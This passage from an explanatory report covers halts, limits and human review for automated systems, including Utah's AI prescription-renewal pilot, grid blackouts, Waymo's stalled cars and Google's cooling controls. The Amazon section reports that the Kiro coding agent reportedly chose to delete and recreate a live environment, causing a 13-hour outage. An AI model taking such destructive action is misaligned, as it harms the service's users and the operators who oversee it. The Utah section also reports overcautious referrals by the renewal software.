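When an insulin pump stays at its maximum rate for a long time, the sensor may be reading too high, which would make more insulin dangerous. Alternatively, a blocked tube may be keeping insulin out of the body, and a higher rate won't help.

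When the 670G lost its sensor data, it delivered insulin for up to 90 minutes at a fixed rate based on the user's recent needs. If the user had not solved the problem by then, the pump switched to a background rate that the user and their clinic had set.

Suppose the program is delivering 1.6 units an hour at 2 a.m. when the sensor fails, and the pump falls back to a preset rate of 0.8. By 6 a.m. the user is 3.2 units short. If one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, they wake up about 160 mg/dL higher than they would have been. If the pump had stopped completely, the difference would be about 320 mg/dL. But if the program had stopped delivery because glucose was falling, the preset rate would add 3.2 units over the same four hours, which could lower it further. To reduce this risk, Insulet's Omnipod 5 compares the preset rate with its own recent estimate of the user's needs and delivers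 the lower of the two.

Users of the 670G spent a lot of time outside automatic mode. In Medtronic's data on 3,141 early users, which Stone and colleagues published in 2018, automatic mode was active 81 percent of the time, so it was off for about four and a half hours a day. Berget and colleagues (2020) followed 92 children and young adults, whose time in automatic mode fell from 66 percent in the first month to 51 percent in the sixth. Lal and colleagues (2019) found that a third of 79 users stopped using automatic mode within a year, mostly because of sensor problems. These figures include times when users switched automatic mode off themselves, but a system that often needs attention gives them a reason to do so.

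Tandem's Control-IQ, a later system, returns to the preset rate after 20 minutes without sensor readings and resumes automatically when they return. An automatic restart makes sense because fresh readings are good evidence that the fault has gone. Control-IQ also caps each automatic correction dose at six units and gives at most one an hour. In a six-month trial by Brown and colleagues (2019), the 112 Control-IQ users had automatic mode active for a median of 90 percent of the time. These users differed from those in the 670G studies, so the two systems can be compared only roughly.

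A preset rate helps only if the pump still runs. In 2024, a fault made Tandem's optional iPhone app crash and restart repeatedly, and the constant communication drained the pump's battery. Some pumps shut down early and stopped delivering insulin. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 224 reports of injuries by mid-April.

### Limits on infusion pumps

Hospital infusion pumps deliver drugs into a vein at a rate that a nurse types in. A "smart" pump checks the rate against a drug library, a list of limits written by the hospital. As at Citigroup, some limits are soft and others hard. For heparin, a hospital might set a soft limit of 2,500 units an hour and a hard limit of 4,000. If a doctor orders 1,000 units an hour and the nurse types 10,000, the pump won't start. If the nurse types 3,000, the pump gives a warning that the nurse can override.

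Trbovich and colleagues (2010) had 24 nurses program pumps on a simulated ward, with errors planted in the orders. When the wrong dose exceeded a hard limit, 75 percent of nurses corrected it on a smart pump, compared with 38 percent on an ordinary one. When the dose exceeded only a soft limit, the smart pump made no difference.

Results on real wards are mixed. Rothschild and colleagues (2005) studied 744 heart-surgery admissions with smart pumps' limits switched on in some periods and off in others. They found 87 serious medication errors with the limits off and 93 with them on, a difference that could be due to chance. The pumps let nurses bypass the drug library, and they did so in about a quarter of infusions. In a Spanish children's intensive care unit, Manrique-Rodríguez and colleagues (2013) counted 92 programming errors that smart pumps had stopped over 17 months, nearly all above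 hard limits. About half could have caused moderate or worse harm. Staff used the library for 78 percent of infusions, and no limit applied to the rest. A hard limit that staff can bypass lacks complete mediation, because some infusions go unchecked. A hospital that gives an agent control of a pump should therefore remove the agent's access to the mode that bypasses the library.

The limits also have to suit the patient. Hospitals keep separate libraries for different wards, and a nurse who selects the adult library for a small child gets limits that may permit a large overdose.

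### A missing limit and a harmful one

Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, described an overdose at the university's hospital in his book *The Digital Doctor* (2015). In 2013 a doctor there wanted to give a 16-year-old boy one 160 mg antibiotic tablet twice a day.

1. The boy weighed 38.6 kg, and the ordering software expected a dose per kilogram for patients under 40 kg. The doctor typed 160, which the software multiplied by 38.6. The order became 38½ tablets.
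2. The software showed an overdose warning. The doctor dismissed it, and so did a pharmacist.
3. A robot packed the tablets.
4. A nurse thought the dose was strange but scanned the bar codes, and the scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order.

The boy took them all, had a seizure and recovered. The error was the same kind as Citigroup's, where a trader typed a value into the quantity field. The scanner missed it because it checked the tablets against the same wrong order. The hospital had decided against hard maximum doses because some of its patients, such as those in drug trials, need unusual amounts. Even a maximum of ten times the normal dose would have stopped this order and blocked very few legitimate ones.

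Hard limits can also harm patients. Strom and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a nearly unavoidable block on prescribing warfarin, a blood thinner, together with an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely. Doctors who encountered the block dropped the order 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the block had delayed treatment for four patients, two of whom needed the antibiotic and two the warfarin. The block lacked a fast enough route for exceptions, whereas an ordinary warning would have let those doctors proceed.

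### Alarm and alert fatigue

Clinicians override most of the warnings they see. Felisberto and colleagues (2024) pooled studies of drug interaction warnings and found that prescribers overrode about 90 percent of them. In a broader review of ordering systems, Poly and colleagues (2020) found average override rates from 46 to 96 percent. An override can be the right decision, and reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of overrides appropriate, depending on the study. At the San Francisco hospital, pharmacists saw a warning on nearly half of all orders, so the warning about 38½ tablets looked much like the others.

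Bedside monitors have the same problem. Drew and colleagues (2014) recorded alarms in five intensive care units for a month and counted 187 audible alarms per bed per day, about one every eight minutes. Of the 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms they checked, 89 percent were false. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly when many recent alarms had been unnecessary. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, listed 80 deaths linked to alarms between 2009 and mid-2012.

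An agent that hands cases to staff adds to this load, especially if most of its halts are false alarms, as they were in Maat's simulated hospital triage. If an agent processes 2,000 requests a day and hands over 28 percent of them, staff get 560 cases. At three minutes each, the reviews take 28 staff hours a day, and staff may start approving cases without reading them.

Fewer and better warnings can change what clinicians do. Korom and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, studied an AI model that reviewed clinicians' decisions during 39,849 visits. It showed green when it had no concerns, yellow for minor ones and red for serious ones, and only red interrupted the clinician. The model also rated decisions in a comparison group, but nobody saw those ratings. By the end of the study, among visits that received a red rating at some point, about 20 percent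 still had one when the visit finished, compared with about 40 percent in the comparison group. Clinicians who saw the warnings also made 13 percent fewer treatment errors.

### Silent trials and pre-agreed changes

Hospitals often test a prediction model in a silent trial, their version of shadow mode. Kwong and colleagues (2022) described one at a children's hospital in Toronto for a model that used ultrasound images to predict which babies had a blocked kidney. In earlier tests the model had scored 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. At the start of the silent trial it scored 0.50. The new patients and images differed from those in its training data, and after the team corrected for this, the score returned to between 0.85 and 0.91. No child's treatment had depended on the faulty version.

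Local tests matter because a model that works in one hospital may fail in another. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely sold model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, on records of about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and would still have raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays.

A silent trial of a clinical model raises an ethical problem that a trial of a refund agent does not. If the model correctly predicts that a patient is about to collapse and the treating team isn't told, the patient may die. A hospital can appoint a clinician outside the treating team to see the most urgent outputs, but each intervention then removes a case from the comparison. Acting on an untested model's false alarms also exposes patients to unnecessary treatment.

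A model that passes will usually need updates. Makers of medical devices normally need the FDA's permission for changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and getting it can take months. Since December 2022, US law has let makers get permission for certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan should include a description of the planned changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

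For example, the maker of an insulin program might agree to a plan to retrain it for a new sensor and release the update only if users' time with low blood sugar stays below 4 percent in a specified test. If the result is 5 percent, the plan doesn't cover the release. The maker would need a new application for the program to give advice on a different drug. The threshold is set before anyone sees the result, like the limit for a replay on a digital twin. Passing the test doesn't show how the update will perform in a particular hospital, so a short silent trial after each update is still worthwhile.

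### Utah's prescription renewals

The best-documented case of staged release for a medical AI agent is in Utah, where software from the company Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for a limited time. Its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains the terms.

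A patient proves their identity and photographs the label on their medicine. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs, then asks the patient about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If its guidelines support a renewal, it sends the renewal to the pharmacy. It refers complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

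The software may renew only 192 listed drugs, none of them controlled substances, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | All later ones | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, after they have gone |

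Accounts of these terms differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, but the agreement set the threshold at 250 patients in total. The state later adopted the stricter rule. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says physicians check a 10 percent sample in phase 2, but the agreement requires them to review every renewal.

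In phase 2, physicians review renewals after they have gone to the pharmacy, but they can still limit the effects of a mistake. If a physician spots one the day after a patient collects 90 tablets, the patient may have taken only one tablet, and a phone call can prevent the other 89 doses. If a drug is dangerous from the first tablet, the physician has to review the renewal before the pharmacy gets it.

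**Results.** The state published figures for the first five months in May. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician. Out of 1,000 requests, this would mean:

| | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal, and the physician agrees | 655 |
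| Software recommends renewal, and the physician wants more information | 65 |
| Software refers the case, and the physician agrees | 193 |
| Software refers the case, and the physician finds this overcautious | 87 |

A second physician then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved 97 percent of the recommended renewals, so for every 1,000 requests, the software recommended about 22 renewals that neither physician approved. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked the cases the first physician had approved. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information the software had gathered. If the software had failed to ask about a new kidney problem, the physician might not have known about it either. The state has since started an independent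 review. Its slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that clinicians agreed with the software as often as with one another.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk from the disagreements as minor to moderate at most. An outside team that attacked the software found possible weaknesses, but the office thought they were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in phase 1.

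### Whether to halt the pilot

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot and complaining that the board had learned of the agreement only after it was made. The state refused a day later, saying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The state can cancel the agreement at any time.

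Refusing or delaying a renewal can harm a patient who then runs out of medicine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medication as prescribed. Only some of those deaths involve a missing renewal, so the estimate doesn't show how many the software could prevent. Patients also have a fallback during a halt, much as an insulin pump can return to a preset rate. Utah pharmacists may dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the amount last dispensed. That gives most patients time to find a doctor, so halting this pilot would probably do little harm.

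The harder dispute was over medical records. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient collected, but a full record may also show failing kidneys, a pregnancy or a hospital's decision to stop the drug. The office considered barring the software from renewing any prescription without the patient's record or a video appointment. It recommended instead that the software urge patients to share their record or book an appointment, but let them decline. By one estimate, 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and the stricter rule could have excluded many of them.

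The memorandum proposed stricter limits for riskier drugs. It recommended taking flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, off the list, and the state has since removed both flecainide and the painkiller butalbital. Patients on certain blood thinners would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at about day 90. This seems a better compromise than one rule for all 192 drugs, because wrongly renewing a blood thinner does much more harm than wrongly renewing vitamin D.

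### What 250 clean renewals show

If 250 renewals produce no harmful errors, the rule of three puts the harmful-error rate at no more than about 1.2 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At 1,000 renewals a month, there could still be up to about 12 harmful errors a month.

| Clean cases | Highest rate they leave open | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | First stage of a newer Utah pilot for acne |
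| 250 | 1.2% | Doctronic's phase 1, or one group of medicines under the new rule |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | Doctronic's phases 1 and 2 together, under the original rule |

In phase 1, a case can count as clean only if the software made no harmful recommendation. A physician can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets it, so a lack of injuries is weak evidence of how the software would perform alone. Some errors also take months to do damage, as when a patient's kidneys slowly decline.

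The change to separate groups was a large improvement. The original rule covered 192 drugs with 250 patients, an average of about 1.3 renewals per drug if each patient needed one. If the new groups are the nine drug classes in the agreement's list, physicians will review 2,250 renewals before all nine groups can advance. But the class of drugs that prevent blood clots contains both aspirin and ticagrelor, a stronger drug. If only ten of that class's 250 renewals are for ticagrelor, the error rate for ticagrelor could still be as high as 26 percent even if physicians find no errors in those ten.

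Physicians would be slow to catch rare errors in Phase 3. Suppose the software issues 2,000 renewals a month, two of them harmful, and physicians review a random 5 percent. They would have about a 10 percent chance of seeing at least one of the harmful renewals in a given month. They would use the same hours better if they reviewed all renewals of high-risk drugs and fewer of the rest.

Doctronic's agreement lists how often physicians agree with its software as a benchmark but sets no threshold. For a second Utah pilot, by Legion Health, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires agreement above 98 percent in the first 250 requests and above 99 percent in the next 1,000. The first test allows at most four disagreements. Software that physicians disagree with 3 percent of the time has about a 13 percent chance of passing it, so the larger second test is necessary. Doctronic's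 91 percent agreement on first review would fall below both thresholds, though the two companies may count disagreements differently. Legion's software renews only psychiatric drugs and must hand over any patient who shows signs of suicidal thoughts, mania, severe side effects or pregnancy.

Any change to the software weakens the evidence from earlier cases. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to be less cautious. That could spare patients some of the 87 unnecessary referrals per 1,000 requests, but it would also let through cases that physicians now see first. The 250 reviews of the cautious version wouldn't cover those cases. According to TechTarget, the legal scholar Michelle Mello has warned that vendors may make significant changes with less scrutiny than the first version received. Something like the FDA's pre-agreed plan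 would suit this problem, with a new set of reviewed cases each time the thresholds change.

Utah has since allowed AI to issue first prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that prescribes creams for mild and moderate acne from a fixed set of treatments. Physicians approve prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance, review those for the next 500 daily, and then check a weekly sample. A hundred cases is a small number, but mistakes in prescribing acne cream do far less harm than mistakes in prescribing blood thinners.

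It is unclear whether federal law allows any of this. Utah can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne app may count as a medical device that needs FDA review. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it doesn't plan to intervene in the renewal programme.

### Agents that act in hospital records

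Most studies of agents that can change hospital records or place orders measure whether the agent completes its task. Few have tested halts, limits or handovers. MedAgentBench (Jiang et al., 2025) gave AI models 300 tasks in a simulated record system with 100 patients. The best model at the time completed 85 percent of the tasks that only required looking something up and 54 percent of those that required changing something. Today's models are much stronger, but a higher score wouldn't show what happens when someone stops an agent halfway through an order.

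Vedadi and colleagues (2025), at Google, tested a handover in which an AI system interviewed actors playing patients in 60 scenarios, then passed a summary and a proposed plan to a physician, who made the decision. The system was not allowed to give individual medical advice. Its interviews and summaries scored higher than those of clinicians working under the same restriction, and the final decisions were better too. The system had no access to live records and couldn't place orders, so the study supports the handover but doesn't show that letting an agent act is safe.

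A halt between two linked orders is probably the most important case to test. Suppose an agent is switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and a circuit breaker trips after it cancels the old drug but before it orders the new one. The patient has no protection against a clot, even though every action in the log was correct. If the agent places the new order first and then halts, the patient may get both drugs and bleed. The record system should hold the two changes and release them together, as CLS does with currency payments. If it can't, the halt should leave the old prescription in force and page a named clinician, with a deadline based on when the next dose is due.

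## Halts and limits in power, transport and computing infrastructure

A company can delay a drug order or a payment by an hour, but an electricity grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. Halting an agent that runs infrastructure can mean switching off the agent or the equipment it controls, and switching off the equipment is often dangerous.

| System | What happens if the equipment stops | What a halt should do |
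|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing job | The results arrive late | Stop the job |
| Driverless car | It may block traffic or an ambulance | Move the car out of the traffic, then stop it |
| Data-centre cooling | Servers overheat within minutes | Hand control to simpler equipment |
| Nuclear reactor | The fuel stays hot | Stop the reaction and keep the cooling running |
| Power grid | Everyone loses power, and a restart takes hours | Disconnect a small part and keep the rest running |

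A nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. Just after operators stop the chain reaction, the fuel still gives off 6 or 7 percent of its full-power heat, about 200 megawatts in a large reactor. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors shut down correctly after the earthquake, but three melted down because the tsunami then knocked out the power for their cooling.

In most of these systems, an operator can safely switch off the agent as long as something simpler takes over at once. Infrastructure also has thousands of separate parts, each with its own rule for when to stop, and this is the harder problem.

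### The Iberian blackout, 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all their electricity. AI played no known part in it. Protective devices disconnected power plants from the grid to save equipment from high voltage, and each disconnection pushed the voltage higher for the plants that remained. *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, summarises the final report that a panel of 49 experts published in March 2026.

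Power plants can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to their output, as the rules required. When a plant produced less, it also absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

Shortly after noon, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. The remaining events in the blackout took a minute and a half.

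| Time | Event | Generation disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, and the voltage rises | |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts | |
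| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current line to France disconnects | |
| 12:33:29 | Total blackout | |

The three disconnections before 12:33:19 removed 2,010 MW. Ten seconds later, Spain and Portugal had lost all their demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to Digital Substation. That total was about 16 times the amount the disconnections had removed. Restoring supply took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in parts of Spain.

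At least ten of the disconnections broke the applicable rules, and pv magazine reports that a significant number of renewable plants disconnected before the voltage at their grid connection reached the required level. Some devices tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. According to Modern Power Systems, the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was at 417.9 kV when the first transformer tripped. That is within the normal European range of 380 to 420 kV.

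Even correct settings would have left little margin. Spanish rules let the grid run at up to 435 kV at times and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An older plant could therefore follow the rules and still disconnect when the voltage was barely above the grid's permitted maximum.

A simple model shows why the margin matters so much. If each disconnection causes g more on average, then n initial disconnections lead to:

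total disconnections = n / (1 − g), for g below 1

When g is 0.5, one disconnection becomes two in total, and when g is 0.9, it becomes ten. At 1 or above, the formula no longer applies and the cascade can run until nothing is left to disconnect. Widening the gap between the normal voltage and the trip threshold lowers g, as does adding a short delay before tripping.

A plant's owner has a reason to prefer a narrow gap, because high voltage can wreck expensive equipment. If the plant disconnects too early, the owner loses some sales, but others bear most of the cost of a blackout. The panel asked regulators to check that companies follow the grid rules and to back those rules with penalties and incentives.

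### Why the emergency controls failed

Both countries had automatic load shedding, a last resort that cuts off some customers so that the rest keep their power. It worked as designed but didn't help, because it is triggered by low frequency, which indicates too little generation. By the time the frequency fell, the cascade could no longer be stopped.

Load shedding can make high voltage worse, because lightly loaded lines tend to run at higher voltage. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) makes this point about load-shedding schemes in general. (Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for the review, and both had an interest in who was blamed.) A circuit breaker for an agent can likewise respond to one kind of fault in a way that aggravates another. For example, pausing a payment agent because of a software error builds up a backlog that floods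 the bank when the agent restarts.

Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. These were available across Spain, but staff had to switch them by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of their capacity was connected. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings had pushed the voltage too low, and had no time to reconnect it. EPRI counted more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage that morning. As part of the remedy for this runaway automatic process, the panel wants the reactors to be controlled automatically too.

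The incident scale that European grid operators use also suits slower faults. It counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. According to the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report on the blackout, the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds. The overvoltage that brought down two countries' grids therefore didn't count as a violation.

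Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, insists that it "did not fail", according to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026). The ENTSO-E panel assigned no liability and found no single cause of the blackout. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had already spotted a gap in the rules for renewable plants and was waiting for regulators to approve a change.

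### North America, 14 August 2003

A small deliberate halt might have limited an earlier blackout. On 14 August 2003, alarm software failed at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, and its operators didn't know. Over the next two hours, three lines touched overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. A protective relay on a fourth line then responded to the heavy load as if it were a short circuit and disconnected that line too. The failure spread across eight US states and Ontario within minutes, and about 50 million people lost power.

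The joint US and Canadian investigation concluded that cutting off 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the fourth line went out of service would have prevented the cascade. The blackout cut off 61,800 MW, about 41 times as much. But someone at FirstEnergy would have had to deliberately black out a large part of two cities without an alarm to prompt them. Operators are more likely to make such a cut, or let software make it, if they have agreed on the conditions beforehand.

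### Waymo in San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, described what happened to its cars in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars requested confirmation at once that staff fell behind, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed.

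A Waymo director told the city's supervisors that the cars had operated well early in the blackout and that requests built up towards evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. A queue like this can grow suddenly. Suppose 20 staff can answer a total of 40 requests a minute. At 30 requests a minute, cars wait a few seconds. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach someone. Waymo hasn't said how many staff it had for each car.

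The city's transport agency, SFCTA, puts the number of stalled cars at more than 1,500. That figure probably counts some cars more than once, since Waymo had reported only about 1,000 cars in the whole Bay Area a month earlier. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, and one delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo acknowledged "a small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

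The surge also slowed Waymo's hotline for emergency crews. City dispatchers called it 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that one wait lasted 53 minutes. This was a common-cause failure, because the same overload that stranded the cars delayed the people trying to get them moved.

Stopping when it is unclear how to proceed is a sensible rule for one driverless car, and makers generally use it (Fortune, 2025). The rule fails when a single event triggers it in hundreds of cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith also questions whether a car that stops in a live traffic lane has reached a safe state, which the engineering standard for driverless cars calls a "minimal risk condition". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what qualifies. Smith also noticed that some Waymo cars were blocking others, which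 is hard to resolve if the software treats each car as independent of the rest.

Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars when an outage is under way, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check from some crossings where a car is unsure. A breaker that trips when the wait in the queue passes one minute would complement this remedy. In the example above, it would trip two minutes after the surge starts. Waymo could then stop sending cars into the area and tell those already there to pull over. It took these steps that evening, but only after congestion had built up. If the breaker tripped unnecessarily, Waymo would lose some fares and some passengers would have to find another way home.

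### Capping the number of halts

Computing services face the same problem when servers halt automatically. Suppose ten servers each run at 80 percent of capacity and halt if load passes 95 percent. If one fails, the other nine run at 89 percent and customers notice nothing. If two fail, the remaining eight reach 100 percent and all halt.

A cap on halts prevents this. If no more than two of the ten may be out at once, the other eight stay on and turn away about 5 percent of requests to get back below 95 percent. Envoy, a widely used program that distributes traffic among servers, has a similar rule. By default, when fewer than half of the servers look healthy, it ignores the health checks and sends traffic to all of them, because a fault in the checks may be more likely than a fault in most of the servers.

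On 20 October 2025, during a long outage at AWS's data centres in Virginia, automatic health checks removed working capacity. They tested new servers before their network connections were ready and marked them as faulty. Engineers restored the capacity by switching off the automatic removal. AWS then said it would limit how much capacity a single load balancer could remove this way.

A cap on how many components can be halted at once is right only when the components it keeps running do no harm. If ten refund agents share a bad instruction and all ten breakers trip, a cap that keeps five agents running means paying out half the wrong refunds. Operators therefore have to decide in advance, for each kind of trip, whether lost service or wrong actions would be worse.

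### Amazon's outages and its AI tools

AWS also had an outage that involved an AI agent, though Amazon and the press disagree about the cause. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS engineers had let its coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system in mid-December. According to GeekWire's summary, Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours.

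Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions), and that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action. The outage affected one service, a tool that shows customers their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. In its reply, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro chose the deletion.

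The newspaper also reported a second outage involving AI. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had occurred in another part of the company.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible, because the permissions allowed the deletion and, if the newspaper's sources are right, the agent chose it. PocketOS lost its database four months later through the same combination of excessive permissions and an agent's decision. Amazon is right that narrower permissions would have prevented the damage whether a person or an agent was acting. Its claim that the agent was incidental is less convincing, because an ordinary tool with excessive permissions deletes an environment only when a person tells it to. AWS's division into regions kept the damage small. Amazon has since required a second person to review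 access to live systems, which will slow some urgent repairs.

The second dispute, in March, concerned Amazon's retail website. The site had four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that kept customers from checking out, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times reported that a briefing note for a meeting about the incidents mentioned a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026). The newspaper said that someone had deleted the reference to AI before the meeting.

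Amazon answered that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that the tool had drawn from an out-of-date internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. A cap on how much of the site any single change can reach at first could have helped. Limits on the agent's permissions would not have, because a person made the change.

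The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites internal documents that described a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 of the most important retail systems, with "controlled friction" for changes to them. Amazon denies that it introduced new approval rules for engineers who use AI tools. Both statements could be true if the reset applied to every change, whether or not the engineer used AI. Neither account shows whether changes made with AI fail more often than others.

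### Google's data-centre cooling

Google's data-centre cooling is an older and better-documented example of limits on an AI system that runs physical equipment. In 2016 a system from Google's AI company DeepMind recommended cooling settings, which staff then applied. In August 2018 DeepMind and Google announced that the system was now changing the settings itself. It used neural networks to predict energy use and was much narrower than today's agents.

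Every five minutes, the system read thousands of sensors, predicted the effect of possible settings and picked those that should use the least energy within the safety limits. Several controls applied before and after a change:

1. The system estimated how confident it was in each option and discarded those with low confidence.
2. It checked the chosen settings against a list of limits that the data centre's operators had written.
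3. The data centre's own control system checked them again before applying them. If the operators allowed cooling water between 8 and 14 °C and the AI asked for 16, the local system would refuse.
4. If the AI broke a limit or lost its connection, the ordinary automatic controls took over. Staff could also switch to those controls at any time.

The second check ran on separate equipment, so a fault in the AI's software couldn't disable it. Both checks used the same written limits, so neither would have caught an error in them. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment could handle, giving up some savings for safety. Even so, savings grew from 12 percent at the start to about 30 percent after nine months.

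Later projects saved less energy but tested the idea more widely. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar system that used 9 and 13 percent less energy than the existing controls at two commercial sites. Meta reported in 2024 that a controller it had trained in a simulator cut cooling-fan energy use by 20 percent at one site. These results don't show that a language-model agent could run a cooling plant safely, but the layers would suit one because the local controls don't depend on how the agent reached its decision.

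### What official guidance asks for

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Australian Signals Directorate published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partner agencies from the US, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and grid switches.

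The guidance has four principles: understand AI and its risks, decide whether it suits the job at all, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and safe failure. Its most specific advice bears directly on halts and limits:

- Language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in these systems.
- The control network should send data out to an AI system, so that the AI needs no permanent way in.
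- A person should stay responsible for decisions that affect safety.
- Operators should be able to switch off AI features, including those that a supplier has built into its equipment, and carry on without them.
- Plans for emergencies should cover failures of the AI, and staff should keep the skills to run the plant by hand.

The advice about data would rule out an agent that sends commands straight from the cloud to a valve. Google's 2018 design sent settings back from the cloud, but a local controller could reject them. The guidance is voluntary and sets no numerical limits, such as a maximum time for returning a plant to manual control. A small water company may also struggle to find out which of its purchased devices contain AI.

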